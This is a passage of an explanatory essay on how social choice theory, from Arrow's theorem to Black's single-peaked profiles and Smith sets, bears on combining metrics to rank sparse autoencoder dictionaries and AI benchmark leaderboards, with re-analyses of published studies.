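Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that if scores are zero or positive and each has an arbitrary unit, every continuous rule that satisfies weak Pareto is a weighted geometric mean, though some of the weights may be zero. A rule is continuous if a tiny change in a score can't cause a jump in how the rule values a dictionary. Their theorem is about rules that rank lists of scores, regardless of which dictionary has which list. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, discusses the results that justify this simplification. A rule with universal domain and IIA that ties any two dictionaries with identical scores can use only the scores. Kevin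 Roberts proved a weaker version in 1980, which Hammond corrects on a minor point.

The geometric mean also has problems when scores can be negative or zero. If scores can be negative, Weymark and Tsui's theorem allows only rules in which one metric determines the ranking by itself. Nebel (2023) gives a simpler proof in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*. Spurious correlation removal can produce negative scores, and so can loss recovered if a reconstruction does more damage than replacing the activations with zeros. Zero scores are a smaller problem. They make the whole product zero, so a dictionary with scores of 0 and 0.9 ties with one that has 0 and 0.5, though it is as good on one metric and better on the other. The strong Pareto condition rules out such ties. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* shows that the geometric mean satisfies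 strong Pareto only when all scores and weights are positive.

Weighted sums need a known exchange rate between the units, such as 0.01 of probing accuracy being worth 0.02 of loss recovered. They don't need a meaningful zero, because shifting all of a metric's scores, as min-max rescaling does, doesn't change the order. Only the gaps between dictionaries matter. If two sets of gaps are each an improvement, their sum is too. Together with weak Pareto and continuity, this leaves only rules that multiply each gap by a fixed weight, which serves as the exchange rate, and add up the results.

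Scores can also share a scale without having units. A lab could set cutoffs on every metric for the grades "poor", "acceptable", "good" and "excellent", and rank dictionaries by their median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that with an odd number of voters this satisfies Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades. The political theorists Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki built a voting method on this idea. Ranking by median grade depends on "good" meaning the same thing on every metric, and the philosopher Michael Morreau showed that a close relative of Arrow's impossibility returns if voters can have very different thresholds. Median grades are also coarse, so dictionaries can tie. With only "good" and "poor", and cutoffs of 0.95 for fidelity, 0.75 for explanation and 0.74 for downstream performance, A, B and C would tie because each is good on two metrics and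 poor on one.

| What the lab can assume | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that satisfy the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order of scores is meaningful | anything that keeps each metric's order | none |
| Each metric has its own arbitrary zero and unit | $a_i + b_i s_i$ | none |
| Zeros are real, units are arbitrary | $b_i s_i$ | weighted geometric means, for positive scores |
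| Exchange rates are known, zeros are arbitrary | $a_i + b s_i$, in a common unit | weighted sums |
| Grades mean the same on every metric | any relabeling of the grades, applied to all metrics | median grade, among others |

### The zeros and units of interpretability scores

L0 has the clearest scale of the usual scores because it is a count. Zero means that no latents are active, and the unit is one latent. But L0 doesn't measure how good a dictionary is. A dictionary with an L0 of 0 is useless, so a lower L0 isn't always better. To use L0 in a geometric mean, a lab would have to divide by it, which would make going from 40 to 20 worth as much as going from 320 to 160. In a weighted sum, the same drop would be worth as much as going from 320 to 300. The count alone doesn't determine which of these is closer to the truth.

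Loss recovered is zero by convention when a reconstruction does as much damage as replacing the activations with zeros. Replacing them with their average instead would give a different baseline and different ratios. The extra loss, $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$, has a real zero, where the reconstruction does no damage. In the earlier example, a dictionary whose reconstructions raised the language model's loss from 2.5 to 2.9 had a loss recovered of 0.96. A second dictionary that raised it to 3.4 would score 0.91, about 5% lower, but its extra loss would be 0.9 instead of 0.4, more than twice as much. A geometric mean would barely separate the two dictionaries if it used loss recovered and would separate them widely if it used extra loss, though both are computed from the same measurements.

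Probing accuracy is better measured from 0.50, the accuracy of guessing, than from 0, because a yes-or-no classifier that is always wrong becomes perfect if you reverse its answers. Karvonen and colleagues' baseline of 0.65, the accuracy from raw entries of the activation vector, is also a reasonable starting point for testing whether the dictionary adds anything. The automated interpretability score also has a guessing baseline, but that baseline changes with the mix of passages, and the score depends on how good the judge is.

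These choices can determine the ranking. The next table shows the product of the three scores for each of A, B and C from the example. This product gives the same order as the geometric mean with equal weights. Fidelity is measured from 0 throughout.

| Zero for explanation | Zero for downstream | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.577 | 0.558 | B, C, A |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.048 | 0.068 | 0.070 | C, B, A |
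| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.028 | C, A, B |

B drops from first to last. With the geometric mean, the lab doesn't have to choose units, but only if it can justify each metric's zero point.

Weighted sums avoid that problem but need exchange rates between the metrics, which have to come from outside them. Gao and colleagues took a step towards this for fidelity by expressing the damage from their SAE as a loss of pretraining compute, which has a price. To put explanation on the same scale, a lab would need something like the cost of the hours analysts lose to misleading descriptions of latents. Gordienko and colleagues class interpretability as an ordinal criterion, meaning that the differences between scores have no meaningful size. If they are right, this conversion isn't possible from the scores alone.

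A lab that wants a dictionary for a single purpose, such as detecting harmful text, is in a better position because it could estimate how much each score contributes to successful detection and use those contributions as weights. But it would first have to measure detection on a number of dictionaries, and it could then rank those dictionaries by detection directly. The weights would be useful mainly for new dictionaries that are impractical to test in full.

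### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Arrow's theorem shows that a rule must fail on some possible set of rankings, but not how often or by how much. Zhang and Hardt tried to measure this on published benchmarks of AI models, treating tasks as the voters. They distinguish benchmarks that average scores from those that rank models by win rate, the probability that a model beats a randomly chosen opponent on a randomly chosen task. Win rate gives the same ranking as the Borda count, so it also violates IIA.

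Zhang and Hardt defined two quantities to study real benchmarks. Diversity measures how much the tasks disagree, from 0 if they all rank the models identically to 1 if their rankings are unrelated. Sensitivity measures how much an irrelevant change can alter the final ranking. They report it both as the share of pairs of models that swap places and as the largest move by a single model, where 1 means a move from one end of the ranking to the other.

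Zhang and Hardt used label noise as the irrelevant change for benchmarks that average scores. Replacing a share of a task's correct answers with random ones pulls every model's score towards the level of guessing. The models stay in the same order on that task, but the gaps between their scores shrink, which is equivalent to changing the task's unit. Zhang and Hardt used an algorithm to search for the amount of noise on each task that would most disturb the final ranking. For benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top 20% of models without the others, then searched for the group of weaker models whose addition would most disturb that ranking.

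| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs swapped | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (8 language tasks) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE (9 language tasks) | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| OpenLLM (6 varied tasks) | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

Among seven benchmarks that average scores, the more diverse ones were also more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 for swapped pairs and 0.77 for the largest move in rank. Among eleven that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50, and in more than half of those eleven, some model could move at least half the length of the ranking.

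Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because if all tasks rank the models identically, changing units or adding a model can't alter the order. Zhang and Hardt also fitted their trend to artificial benchmarks, including one with a single repeated task and one with random scores. These sit near opposite ends of the trend by design, so the correlation among real benchmarks may be weaker. The sensitivity figures are also for the worst case the algorithm could find. Accidental changes would usually do less harm, and replacing nearly all of a task's labels with random ones is a substantial change. But OpenLLM remained unstable under milder noise. When every task kept at least half of its labels, 13% of pairs could swap, and one model could move 45% of the way through the ranking.

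Zhang and Hardt didn't study sparse autoencoders. Their benchmarks mostly use different questions to measure the same kind of thing, such as whether a model answers correctly, while dictionary metrics measure different qualities, some of which worsen as others improve. A suite of dictionary metrics is therefore probably closer to OpenLLM than to GLUE. A lab could make its ranking more stable by keeping only metrics that agree, but it would lose the information it used several metrics to get.

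### Is IIA too strong?

IIA is the condition that critics of Arrow's theorem most often want to drop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that surprisingly little has been said to justify it. Arrow gave the example of a candidate who dies after the vote, and argued that voters' rankings of that candidate shouldn't affect the choice among the survivors. But IIA is about what happens when preferences change, and nobody's preferences change in this example. The political scientist Gerry Mackie adds that "irrelevant" is misleading. In the 2000 US presidential election, IIA would require the order of Gore and Bush not to depend on how voters ranked Nader, even though he was on the ballot.

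For dictionaries, the best argument along these lines is that the other candidates show how large a gap is. If B beats A on explanation with twenty dictionaries between them, and A beats B on fidelity with none between them, then B's lead is probably more significant. The Borda count uses this information. Doing so isn't arbitrary, because a weaker condition than IIA permits it. That condition lets the order of two dictionaries depend only on how each metric ranks them and how many dictionaries it places between them. The Borda count satisfies it because a dictionary that a metric ranks above both or below both adds the same number of points to each.

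The argument is strongest for voters who can only submit rankings. A lab has the scores, so it can see the gaps directly without inferring them from the number of dictionaries in between. That number also depends on how many similar dictionaries are included, as the copies of D showed.

A common defense of IIA concerns strategic voting. Rules that break it often let voters gain by misreporting their preferences, such as by putting their favorite's strongest rival last. This argument doesn't apply directly to metrics, which have no interests, but the people who train dictionaries do have interests, and they decide which ones to submit. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a related weakness of win rates. Researchers like win rates because they remove the influence of scales and outliers, but a model's win rate can fall without any change in its own scores when a rival is trained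 specifically for one dataset and overtakes it there. If the rival was already ahead of a third model on that dataset, the third model's win rate stays the same, and it can pass the first model in the final ranking.

How much this matters depends on what the ranking is for. A lab choosing one of five finished dictionaries can use the Borda count without much worry, because nobody will add a sixth that reverses the order. But researchers cite a public leaderboard as evidence that one recipe beats another, and under the Borda count a later submission can reverse that order even if nobody retrains or retests either recipe. IIA is therefore a reasonable requirement for a leaderboard, and one that satisfies it needs either defensible zero points for its metrics or agreed exchange rates between them, unless it gives up one of Arrow's other conditions.

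## Patterns of disagreement that still allow a consistent ranking

The proof of Arrow's theorem depends on the cyclic rankings from the example (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B). If a lab's metrics never produce anything like them, the proof doesn't apply. Pairwise majority is then attractive because it breaks only one of Arrow's conditions, social ordering, and only when the votes form a cycle or an inconsistent set of ties.

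Social choice theorists call a set of rankings, one from each voter, a profile. Since the 1940s they have looked for kinds of profile that cannot produce a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues, who found the cycle of GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, took two such kinds from the older literature, added a third, and counted how often the rankings given by real benchmarks' metrics fit each kind.

### Single-peaked profiles

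A profile is single-peaked if the candidates can be arranged in a line so that each voter has one favorite and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. The favorites can differ, but the line has to be the same for every voter. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives the example of politicians choosing an income tax rate, where a politician whose first choice is 20% would hardly rank 70% above 40%.

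Gordienko and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models covering 57 subjects. They compared two versions of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on the questions about human aging. Lower is better for time and length.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

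Accuracy steadily worsens and time steadily improves down the table, while length is best in the middle. A different model is best on each metric, but a majority vote still gives a consistent ranking: GPT-4-0613, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4-1106.

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always happens when the profile is single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. When the metrics are sorted from left to right by where their top candidates lie on the line, the top candidate of the middle metric, which here is length, beats every other candidate. Any candidate to its left ranks below it on the middle metric and on every metric sorted after the middle one, and together those metrics are a majority. The same reasoning works for candidates to its right. If the lab removes the winner, the rankings of the remaining candidates are still single-peaked on the same line, so the argument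 gives a second place, then a third, and so on.

If rankings are single-peaked, then of any three candidates, the one in the middle of the line can never come last, because the ranking would have to fall and then rise again. The cyclic profile is not single-peaked, since A, B and C each come last on one metric. The condition gets much stricter as candidates are added. Of the 120 possible rankings of five dictionaries, only 16 fit a given line.

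With an even number of voters, majority voting can still produce inconsistent ties. Elkind and colleagues give an example with four voters, two who rank the candidates B, A, C and two who rank them C, B, A. These rankings are single-peaked on the line A, B, C. A ties with C, and C ties with B, yet all four voters put B above A. SAEBench has eight metrics, so a lab using all of them could have this problem. The lab can avoid it by leaving one metric out or counting one twice, which makes the number odd. Gordienko and colleagues note that repeating a metric's ranking, which gives it more weight, doesn't stop a profile from being single-peaked.

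### Group-separable and distance-restricted profiles

A profile is group-separable if every set of candidates splits into two groups such that each voter ranks one whole group above the other. The voters can disagree about which group is better. Suppose a lab has two dictionaries from recipe P and two from recipe Q:

- Fidelity: P1, P2, Q1, Q2
- Explanation: Q1, Q2, P2, P1
- Downstream: Q2, Q1, P1, P2

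The four dictionaries split into two groups by recipe, P and Q, and any three of them also split by recipe. Two of the three metrics rank the Q group above the P group. Two also favor Q1 over Q2, and two favor P1 over P2, so the majority ranking is Q1, Q2, P1, P2. This profile isn't single-peaked, because each of the three metrics ranks a different dictionary last.

Kenichi Inada proved in the 1960s that pairwise majority always ranks a group-separable profile consistently if the number of voters is odd. A majority decides which of two groups goes on top, and repeating this step within each group settles the rest of the order. With an even number of voters, two groups can tie. A dictionary in one group then ties with two dictionaries in the other, even if every metric ranks those two in the same order. The cyclic profile isn't group-separable either. Any split of three dictionaries leaves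 one alone, and every metric would have to rank that one first or last, but A, B and C each come second on one metric.

Gordienko and colleagues' own condition covers metrics that nearly agree. A profile is distance-restricted to degree 1 if any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair. For example, two metrics might rank four dictionaries A, B, C, D while a third ranks them A, C, B, D. If one metric swapped B and C and another swapped C and D, they would disagree with each other on two pairs, so all the disagreement must concern a single pair. The vote decides the order of that pair and the metrics agree on every other pair, so the theorem also holds for even numbers of metrics. It does not extend to degree 2, because any two rankings in the cyclic profile disagree on exactly two pairs.

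Amartya Sen found a broader condition in 1966 that covers all of these cases. Among any three candidates, there must be at least one that no metric ranks first, one that none ranks second, or one that none ranks last. Gordienko and colleagues left this condition out of their tests because it is hard to interpret for a benchmark. But Elkind and colleagues explain that if a profile satisfies it, the majority ranking stays consistent however many votes each metric gets, as long as the total is odd. If the profile doesn't satisfy it, some choice of votes produces a cycle, as equal votes do in the cyclic profile.

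### How orderly real metrics are

Gordienko and colleagues ran their main test on results from HELM, a public evaluation framework that reports several metrics for 23 language models on MMLU. They dropped one model that had results in only five subjects and formed 83 sets from the other 22. They chose 23 of the sets by hand, for example by grouping models from the same company, and drew the other 60 at random. Most sets have three to five models, and the largest has nine.

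The study used six metrics. Four measure accuracy and differ only in how much stray text or formatting they tolerate, while the other two are running time and answer length. There are 42 ways to choose three to six of these metrics, which makes 83 × 42 = 3,486 settings. Each setting has one profile per subject, for a total of 198,702 profiles.

Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of the profiles, compared with 66.64% for random rankings with the same numbers of models and metrics. All three conditions were also more common than chance:

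| Condition | HELM MMLU profiles | Random profiles | Settings where it held in all 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | 69.1% | 34.7% | 40.9% |
| Group-separable | 76.9% | 36.6% | 34.7% |
| Distance-restricted to degree 1 | 28.1% | 5.4% | 13.2% |

The last column depends on how they handled tied scores. They broke ties alphabetically for every metric, which makes the rankings agree more than the scores do. When they broke ties at random, the share of settings that were single-peaked in every subject fell from 40.9% to 30.3%, but the share of profiles with a consistent majority hardly changed.

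These results are compatible with the cycles found in 51 of the 57 subjects, because a subject counted as cyclic if any three models formed a cycle on any three metrics from a wider list of six. With 22 models, that gives about 30,000 combinations to check per subject, so finding at least one cycle is not surprising. The 44 subjects where adding a model reversed an existing order came from a similar search. Such searches find failures easily, so the share of consistent majorities is a better guide to how often someone comparing a few models would run into one.

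That share depends heavily on which metrics are in the vote. With three metrics, the results were:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The four accuracy metrics are nearly duplicates, so any two of them decide almost every vote. This is the same problem as counting both normalized MSE and explained variance, and it explains the middle row. Of the 20 ways to choose three metrics, 16 include at least two accuracy metrics.

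The last row is the relevant one for dictionaries, whose metrics measure different things, and its rate of consistent majorities is no better than chance. Gordienko and colleagues report that three random rankings give a consistent majority in 94.4% of cases with three models and 67.6% with five. For four models, counting the possible profiles gives 83.0%. Averaged over the sizes of the 83 sets, the chance rate is between 80% and 83%, and the observed rate is 80.84%. Single-peakedness was less common than chance, at 39.8% compared with 46.1% for random rankings on the same sets. So the structure in HELM MMLU seems to come mostly from metrics that measure the same thing.

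Results from two older classifier benchmarks fit this reading. PMLB compares six classifiers on 63 datasets using accuracy and two kinds of robustness, which are related metrics. OpenML compares seven classifiers on 80 datasets using accuracy, training time and running time, which conflict more. The HELM MMLU row below uses one accuracy metric, along with time and length.

| Benchmark | Profiles | At least one condition holds | Consistent majority | One candidate beats all others |
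|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 4,731 | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 63 | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 80 | 5% | 50% | 76% |

None of the OpenML datasets were single-peaked, and only four were group-separable. Half of the datasets still had a consistent majority ranking, but this isn't strong evidence of structure because the chance rate for seven candidates is between 68% (the rate for five) and 14% (the rate for nine). PMLB's rate of 81% is clearly above chance for six candidates.

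A consistent ranking can also be fragile. Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test questions for the 3,825 HELM MMLU profiles that had one. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. Changing each model's running time by up to 10% could alter the ranking in about a third of the profiles.

### From a failed test to a shortlist

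The three conditions are sufficient for a consistent ranking but not necessary, so failing them doesn't settle the matter. Gordienko and colleagues recommend the following procedure, applied to each dataset:

1. Turn each metric into a ranking and test whether the profile satisfies one of the three conditions. If it does, use the majority ranking.
2. If not, compare every pair by majority anyway. If the result is a consistent ranking, report it.
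3. If the result isn't consistent, check whether one candidate beats all the others. A user who only needs one model can stop there.
4. Otherwise, report the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, along with the conflicts inside the group. Users can then choose from this shortlist according to their own priorities, such as accuracy.

The shortlist in the last step is called the Smith set. On OpenML, 40 datasets had a full ranking and another 21 had a single winner. Of the remaining 19, 18 had a Smith set smaller than the full list of classifiers. In the example with dictionaries A, B, C and D, the Smith set is A, B and C, which rules out D but doesn't help the lab choose among the other three.

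A Smith set can include a dictionary that nobody should choose. Consider four dictionaries with these rankings:

- Fidelity: W, X, Y, Z
- Explanation: Z, W, X, Y
- Downstream: Y, Z, W, X

Dictionary W is better than dictionary X on every metric. But X beats Y by two metrics to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats W, so all four are in the Smith set. A lab should therefore remove dominated dictionaries, such as X, before it publishes a shortlist.

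A benchmark with many datasets also needs to combine the rankings from each one. Gordienko and colleagues do this by choosing the most central ranking, a generalization of the median. The method requires a consistent ranking for every dataset, so it cannot be used if any dataset produces a cycle. For dictionaries, a layer of a language model might play the role of a dataset.

The partial orders of Rodemann and Blocher are a more cautious alternative. Besides the three algorithms for training neural networks, they compared 11 optimization algorithms on a standard suite of test problems. An earlier study had used a Borda count to put these 11 into one complete order. The three most typical partial rankings agreed only about the bottom of the list. Random search came last, another algorithm came just above it, and two more came above that. The other seven were unordered. Rodemann and Blocher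 question whether a complete order makes sense when there is so little agreement.

Partial rankings can also expose exaggerated claims. Researchers who developed an algorithm called DVC reported that it did slightly worse than a rival on two of 13 test problems and better on all the others. Rodemann and Blocher found that, on the most typical problem of the 13, DVC dominated only four of its six rivals. The same check would be useful for claims that a new SAE recipe outperforms existing ones.

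Partial rankings order fewer pairs as the number of metrics grows. If eight metrics were unrelated, one dictionary would dominate another in only 1 of 128 pairs. Pairwise majority can order many more pairs, but only by ranking one dictionary above another even when some metrics disagree. A partial ranking includes only the orderings that hold under any reasonable weighting of the metrics, while a majority ranking or a Smith set helps someone who has to choose a dictionary and accepts counting every metric equally.

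### Dictionaries ordered by L0

Nobody appears to have tested whether SAE metrics are single-peaked or counted the majority cycles among them, so the claims about L0 below are inferred from how individual metrics behave.

If a lab trains one recipe at several values of L0, the dictionaries can be ordered along a line by L0. Each metric may have one best region on that line, since explanation scores tend to favor low L0, fidelity favors high L0, and sparse probing favors something in between. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports a compatible pattern on three language models, where automated interpretability was strongest at low L0 and gradually weakened, while RAVEL improved at moderate levels. Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 made token-pattern explanations worse but improved two other scores. Even metrics that rank the dictionaries in opposite orders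 don't prevent a consistent ranking here, because a ranking and its exact reverse are single-peaked on the same line.

Suppose five dictionaries have L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, and the best value is 20 for explanation, 80 for probing and 320 for loss recovered. If each metric gets steadily worse as L0 moves away from its best value, the profile is single-peaked. By Black's theorem, the majority ranking is then consistent, and the dictionary with an L0 of 80 ranks first because 80 is the median of the three best values.

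But explanation and loss recovered then cancel out on every pair, since one always ranks the sparser dictionary higher and the other the denser one. The majority ranking is therefore the same as the probing ranking. Over a range of L0 values, this three-way vote would make probing a dictator in Arrow's sense. The theorems of Black and Inada don't prevent this, because they rule out a dictator across all the profiles that fit the condition, and these metrics would produce only a narrow subset of those profiles.

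The winner also depends on which metrics the lab includes. Suppose it adds RAVEL, which is best at an L0 of 320, and SCR, which is best at 80. The five best L0 values are then 20, 80, 80, 320 and 320, and the median is still 80. If the lab uses normalized MSE instead of SCR, the values become 20, 80, 320, 320 and 320, and the densest dictionary wins. A lab could use such a vote to choose an L0, but it would first have to justify how many of its metrics are best at high L0.

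Single-peakedness could also fail within one recipe. Explanation scores may fall and then rise again as L0 increases, since Gao and colleagues' dictionary with 512 of its 2,048 latents active was easy to explain. The metrics could then produce a cycle. For example, explanation might rank three dictionaries sparse, dense, medium, while probing ranks them medium, sparse, dense and loss recovered ranks them dense, medium, sparse. The sparse dictionary would then beat the dense one on two of the three metrics, the dense one would beat the medium one on two, and the medium one would beat the sparse one on two. Keeping L0 between 20 and 200, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparing recipes, would make this less likely.

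Recipes have no obvious order along a line, because comparing them at matched L0 removes the one natural ordering. Adding a second dimension, such as the number of latents, doesn't solve the problem. Elkind and colleagues show that with two lines instead of one, every profile of up to four candidates counts as single-peaked, including the cyclic one, so the condition no longer rules out cycles. Group separability might hold in some cases. If a large difference in L0 affects every metric more than the choice of recipe does, the dictionaries would split into a sparse group and a dense group. But three or more recipes within one group could still form a cycle.

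The closest evidence is from Chanin, who measured how closely pairs of SAE metrics agree, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.44 for four dictionaries from two recipes, each trained at two sparsity levels, but only 0.08 for four variants of a single recipe. These averages don't show whether cycles occur, because metrics can disagree strongly and still be single-peaked. An average near 0 among similar dictionaries could also mean that the rankings are mostly noise. Even then, a majority vote of three metrics would give a consistent ranking of four dictionaries about 83% of the time, so consistency alone would be no reason to trust the ranking.

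Removing uninformative metrics may eliminate some disagreement. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) compared language models on a financial text task and found no majority cycles. Different ways of combining the metrics gave different rankings, but they gave the same ranking without the metrics that couldn't reliably distinguish the models. This is a single case, and the paper notes that cycles are more likely with larger and more varied sets of models.

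A test on SAE metrics would need little new work, since Karvonen and colleagues have already scored over 200 dictionaries. For one recipe with a fixed number of latents, a researcher could order the dictionaries by L0 and check whether any metric falls and then rises by more than its measurement noise. For different recipes at matched L0, the researcher could count majority cycles. Both tests should use random rankings of the same number of dictionaries as a baseline and count near-duplicate metrics only once.

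## Published leaderboards re-ranked under other rules

Applying other rules to the scores in a published leaderboard shows how much its ranking depends on the rule, without a new experiment. Most studies that do this use language model benchmarks, where the voters are tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, rather than metrics. The models are years out of date, but the rules haven't changed, so the studies still show how the choice of rule affects a ranking.

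### How often the winner changes

Rofin and colleagues applied the eight rules of their framework to three leaderboards. GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, test how well a system understands text, and both normally rank systems by mean score across tasks. VALUE tests how well systems answer questions about videos, search for videos and caption them. The study used 30 entries from GLUE, 22 from SuperGLUE and 7 from VALUE. One entry on each leaderboard is a human baseline, the scores people got on the same tasks.

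| Rule | What decides the ranking | GLUE winner | SuperGLUE winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (for comparison) | average score | ERNIE | ERNIE |
| Borda | points by position | ERNIE | ERNIE |
| Dowdall | 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on | ERNIE | humans |
| Plurality | number of first places | ERNIE and humans tie | humans |
| Threshold | fewest last places, with ties broken by next-to-last places | StructBERT + CLEVER | T5 + UDG |
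| Baldwin | Borda, repeatedly dropping the lowest scorer and recounting | ERNIE | ERNIE and humans tie |
| Condorcet | beats every other entry by majority | ERNIE | none |
| Copeland | entries it beats by majority, minus entries that beat it | ERNIE | humans |
| Minimax | mildest worst defeat | ERNIE | ERNIE and humans tie |

Two of the eight rules changed the result on GLUE and seven changed it on SuperGLUE, counting ties and the one case with no winner as changes. On SuperGLUE, the humans' mean was only 0.83 points below ERNIE's, and they came first on more tasks than any system did. On GLUE, the mean ranked the humans 15th, but Dowdall ranked them 2nd. Researchers had taken language models' higher means as a sign that GLUE was saturated, with little left to learn from it, but whether models had overtaken people there depended partly on the ranking rule.

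On VALUE, Copeland, Minimax and Condorcet ranked the human baseline first instead of the system with the highest mean score. The baseline covered only 6 of the 11 tasks, and the other rules could not rank an entry with missing scores. When Rofin and colleagues removed the humans, every rule gave the same winner as the mean.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, recommend Kemeny's rule but approximate it with the faster Borda count. They compared Borda with the mean on more than 270,000 scores. The two rules put more than 95% of pairs of systems in the same order on GLUE (this time with 105 entries) and SuperGLUE, and about 91% on the multilingual benchmark XTREME. The winner never changed, but the system that the mean ranked third on XTREME fell to sixth under Borda.

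The rules agreed much less on nine datasets of generated text, such as summaries and translations, where they combined metrics instead of tasks. Colombo and colleagues compared the mean with two versions of Borda. The pooled version counts each metric's ranking on each text as a separate vote. The two-step version combines the votes within each metric, then combines the metrics. The three methods ranked three different systems first on eight of the nine datasets, and they never agreed on the top three. The correlation between the mean and the two-step version ranged from 0.01 to 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Between the mean and the pooled version, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.23.

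A lab ranking dictionaries would face the same choice between pooling and aggregating in two steps. If each of the 35 sparse probing tasks in SAEBench counted as one vote, probing would have 35 votes and loss recovered would have one.

Rofin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between the Borda and mean rankings on GLUE, while Colombo and colleagues report 0.92. The higher figure is probably the better guide, because 0.41 is hard to reconcile with Rofin and colleagues' other results. They found the same seven systems at the top of both rankings and the same seven at the bottom. Every pair of systems from different groups is therefore in the same order in both rankings, so a correlation of 0.41 would require about four-fifths of the pairs within the top, middle and bottom groups to be reversed. That is very unlikely for two rules that otherwise agree.

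A clear favorite ranks first under almost any rule. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) used nine voting rules to rank eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games. Rainbow won under all nine. Only A3C changed position relative to the others, ranging from second under plurality to fifth under Borda and Copeland. A3C was the only program built on a different family of learning algorithms, and it came first on many games but did poorly on others. On AgentBench, which tests 25 language models on eight practical tasks, GPT-4 was first under every rule.

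So the rule matters most when the leaders are close or when one candidate has an uneven profile. Dictionaries often have both problems.

### Choosing the voters

Changing the tasks while keeping the rule can have as large an effect. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues ranked 55 models by their mean score on every possible subset of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 subsets of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the subsets differed in their top three models. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, they dropped one task at a time and found a different winner in two of the four cases they list.

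SAEBench also has eight metrics, so a lab reporting only four of them could choose from the same 70 combinations. SAEBench rankings could vary even more, because its metrics have less in common than the SuperGLUE tasks do.

A carefully chosen smaller set of tasks can still work well. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) searched all 15,504 ways to pick five of a vision benchmark's 20 tasks, and found many subsets whose ranking closely matched the ranking on all 20. To check that this wasn't just a result of searching so many subsets, the study left out a pair of models and chose a subset using the others. That subset usually put the missing pair in the same order as the full ranking. This doesn't contradict Dehghani and colleagues, who looked at every subset and not only the best ones. The study also treats the full ranking as correct,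 so a good subset only reproduces that ranking with fewer tasks.

A lab has even more freedom if it can choose the task weights. Rofin and colleagues calculated which systems could beat every other system on a weighted majority of tasks, given some choice of weights. On SuperGLUE, 10 of the 22 entries could. T5, for example, wins if two of the tasks get half the weight each and the rest get none. Those weights would need a justification, but someone promoting T5 could find one.

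In another test, they ranked seven language models for a hypothetical user who gave performance a weight of 0.4 and efficiency and fairness 0.3 each. Efficiency had four measures for every task (power, running time, GPU use and carbon footprint), while fairness had three social bias datasets in total. An unweighted Borda count therefore favored DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, which are smaller versions of other models and need less computation. With the weights applied, the top three were DistilBERT, ALBERT and BERT. Ranking the models within each group first, then applying the same weights, changed the order to ALBERT, BERT and DistilBERT. Although performance had the largest weight, DeBERTa, which performed best on the tasks, came first in neither weighted ranking.

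The user's weights alone did not determine the winner. A lab that says it weights fidelity, explanation and downstream performance equally would also have to say whether it ranks within each group first.

### Robust to what?

Rofin et al. and Colombo et al. both conclude that voting is more robust than taking the mean. A ranking is robust to a change if it stays nearly the same after that change, so the claim is incomplete unless it specifies the change. Different studies tested different changes, and no rule did best for all of them.

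| Change | Rule that did well | Rule that did badly | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed scores on some tasks | two-step Borda | mean | Colombo and colleagues |
| Fewer tasks | Borda | mean | Colombo and colleagues |
| Missing scores | Copeland | mean, on two of three benchmarks | Rofin and colleagues |
| Extra entries | mean | Borda and Dowdall | Rofin and colleagues |
| New games | Copeland and approval voting | Borda | Lanctot and colleagues |
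| Training on the test tasks | mean win rate, which matches Borda | mean, median and pairwise majority | *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* |

The tests with fewer tasks and with missing scores compared each rule's ranking with the ranking the same rule gave on the full data. This measures consistency, which a rule can achieve by ignoring information. For example, ranking the systems alphabetically would get a perfect score. The test with missing scores also put the mean at a disadvantage, because Rofin and colleagues filled in missing scores with medians before taking the mean, while Copeland skipped any comparison that lacked a score.

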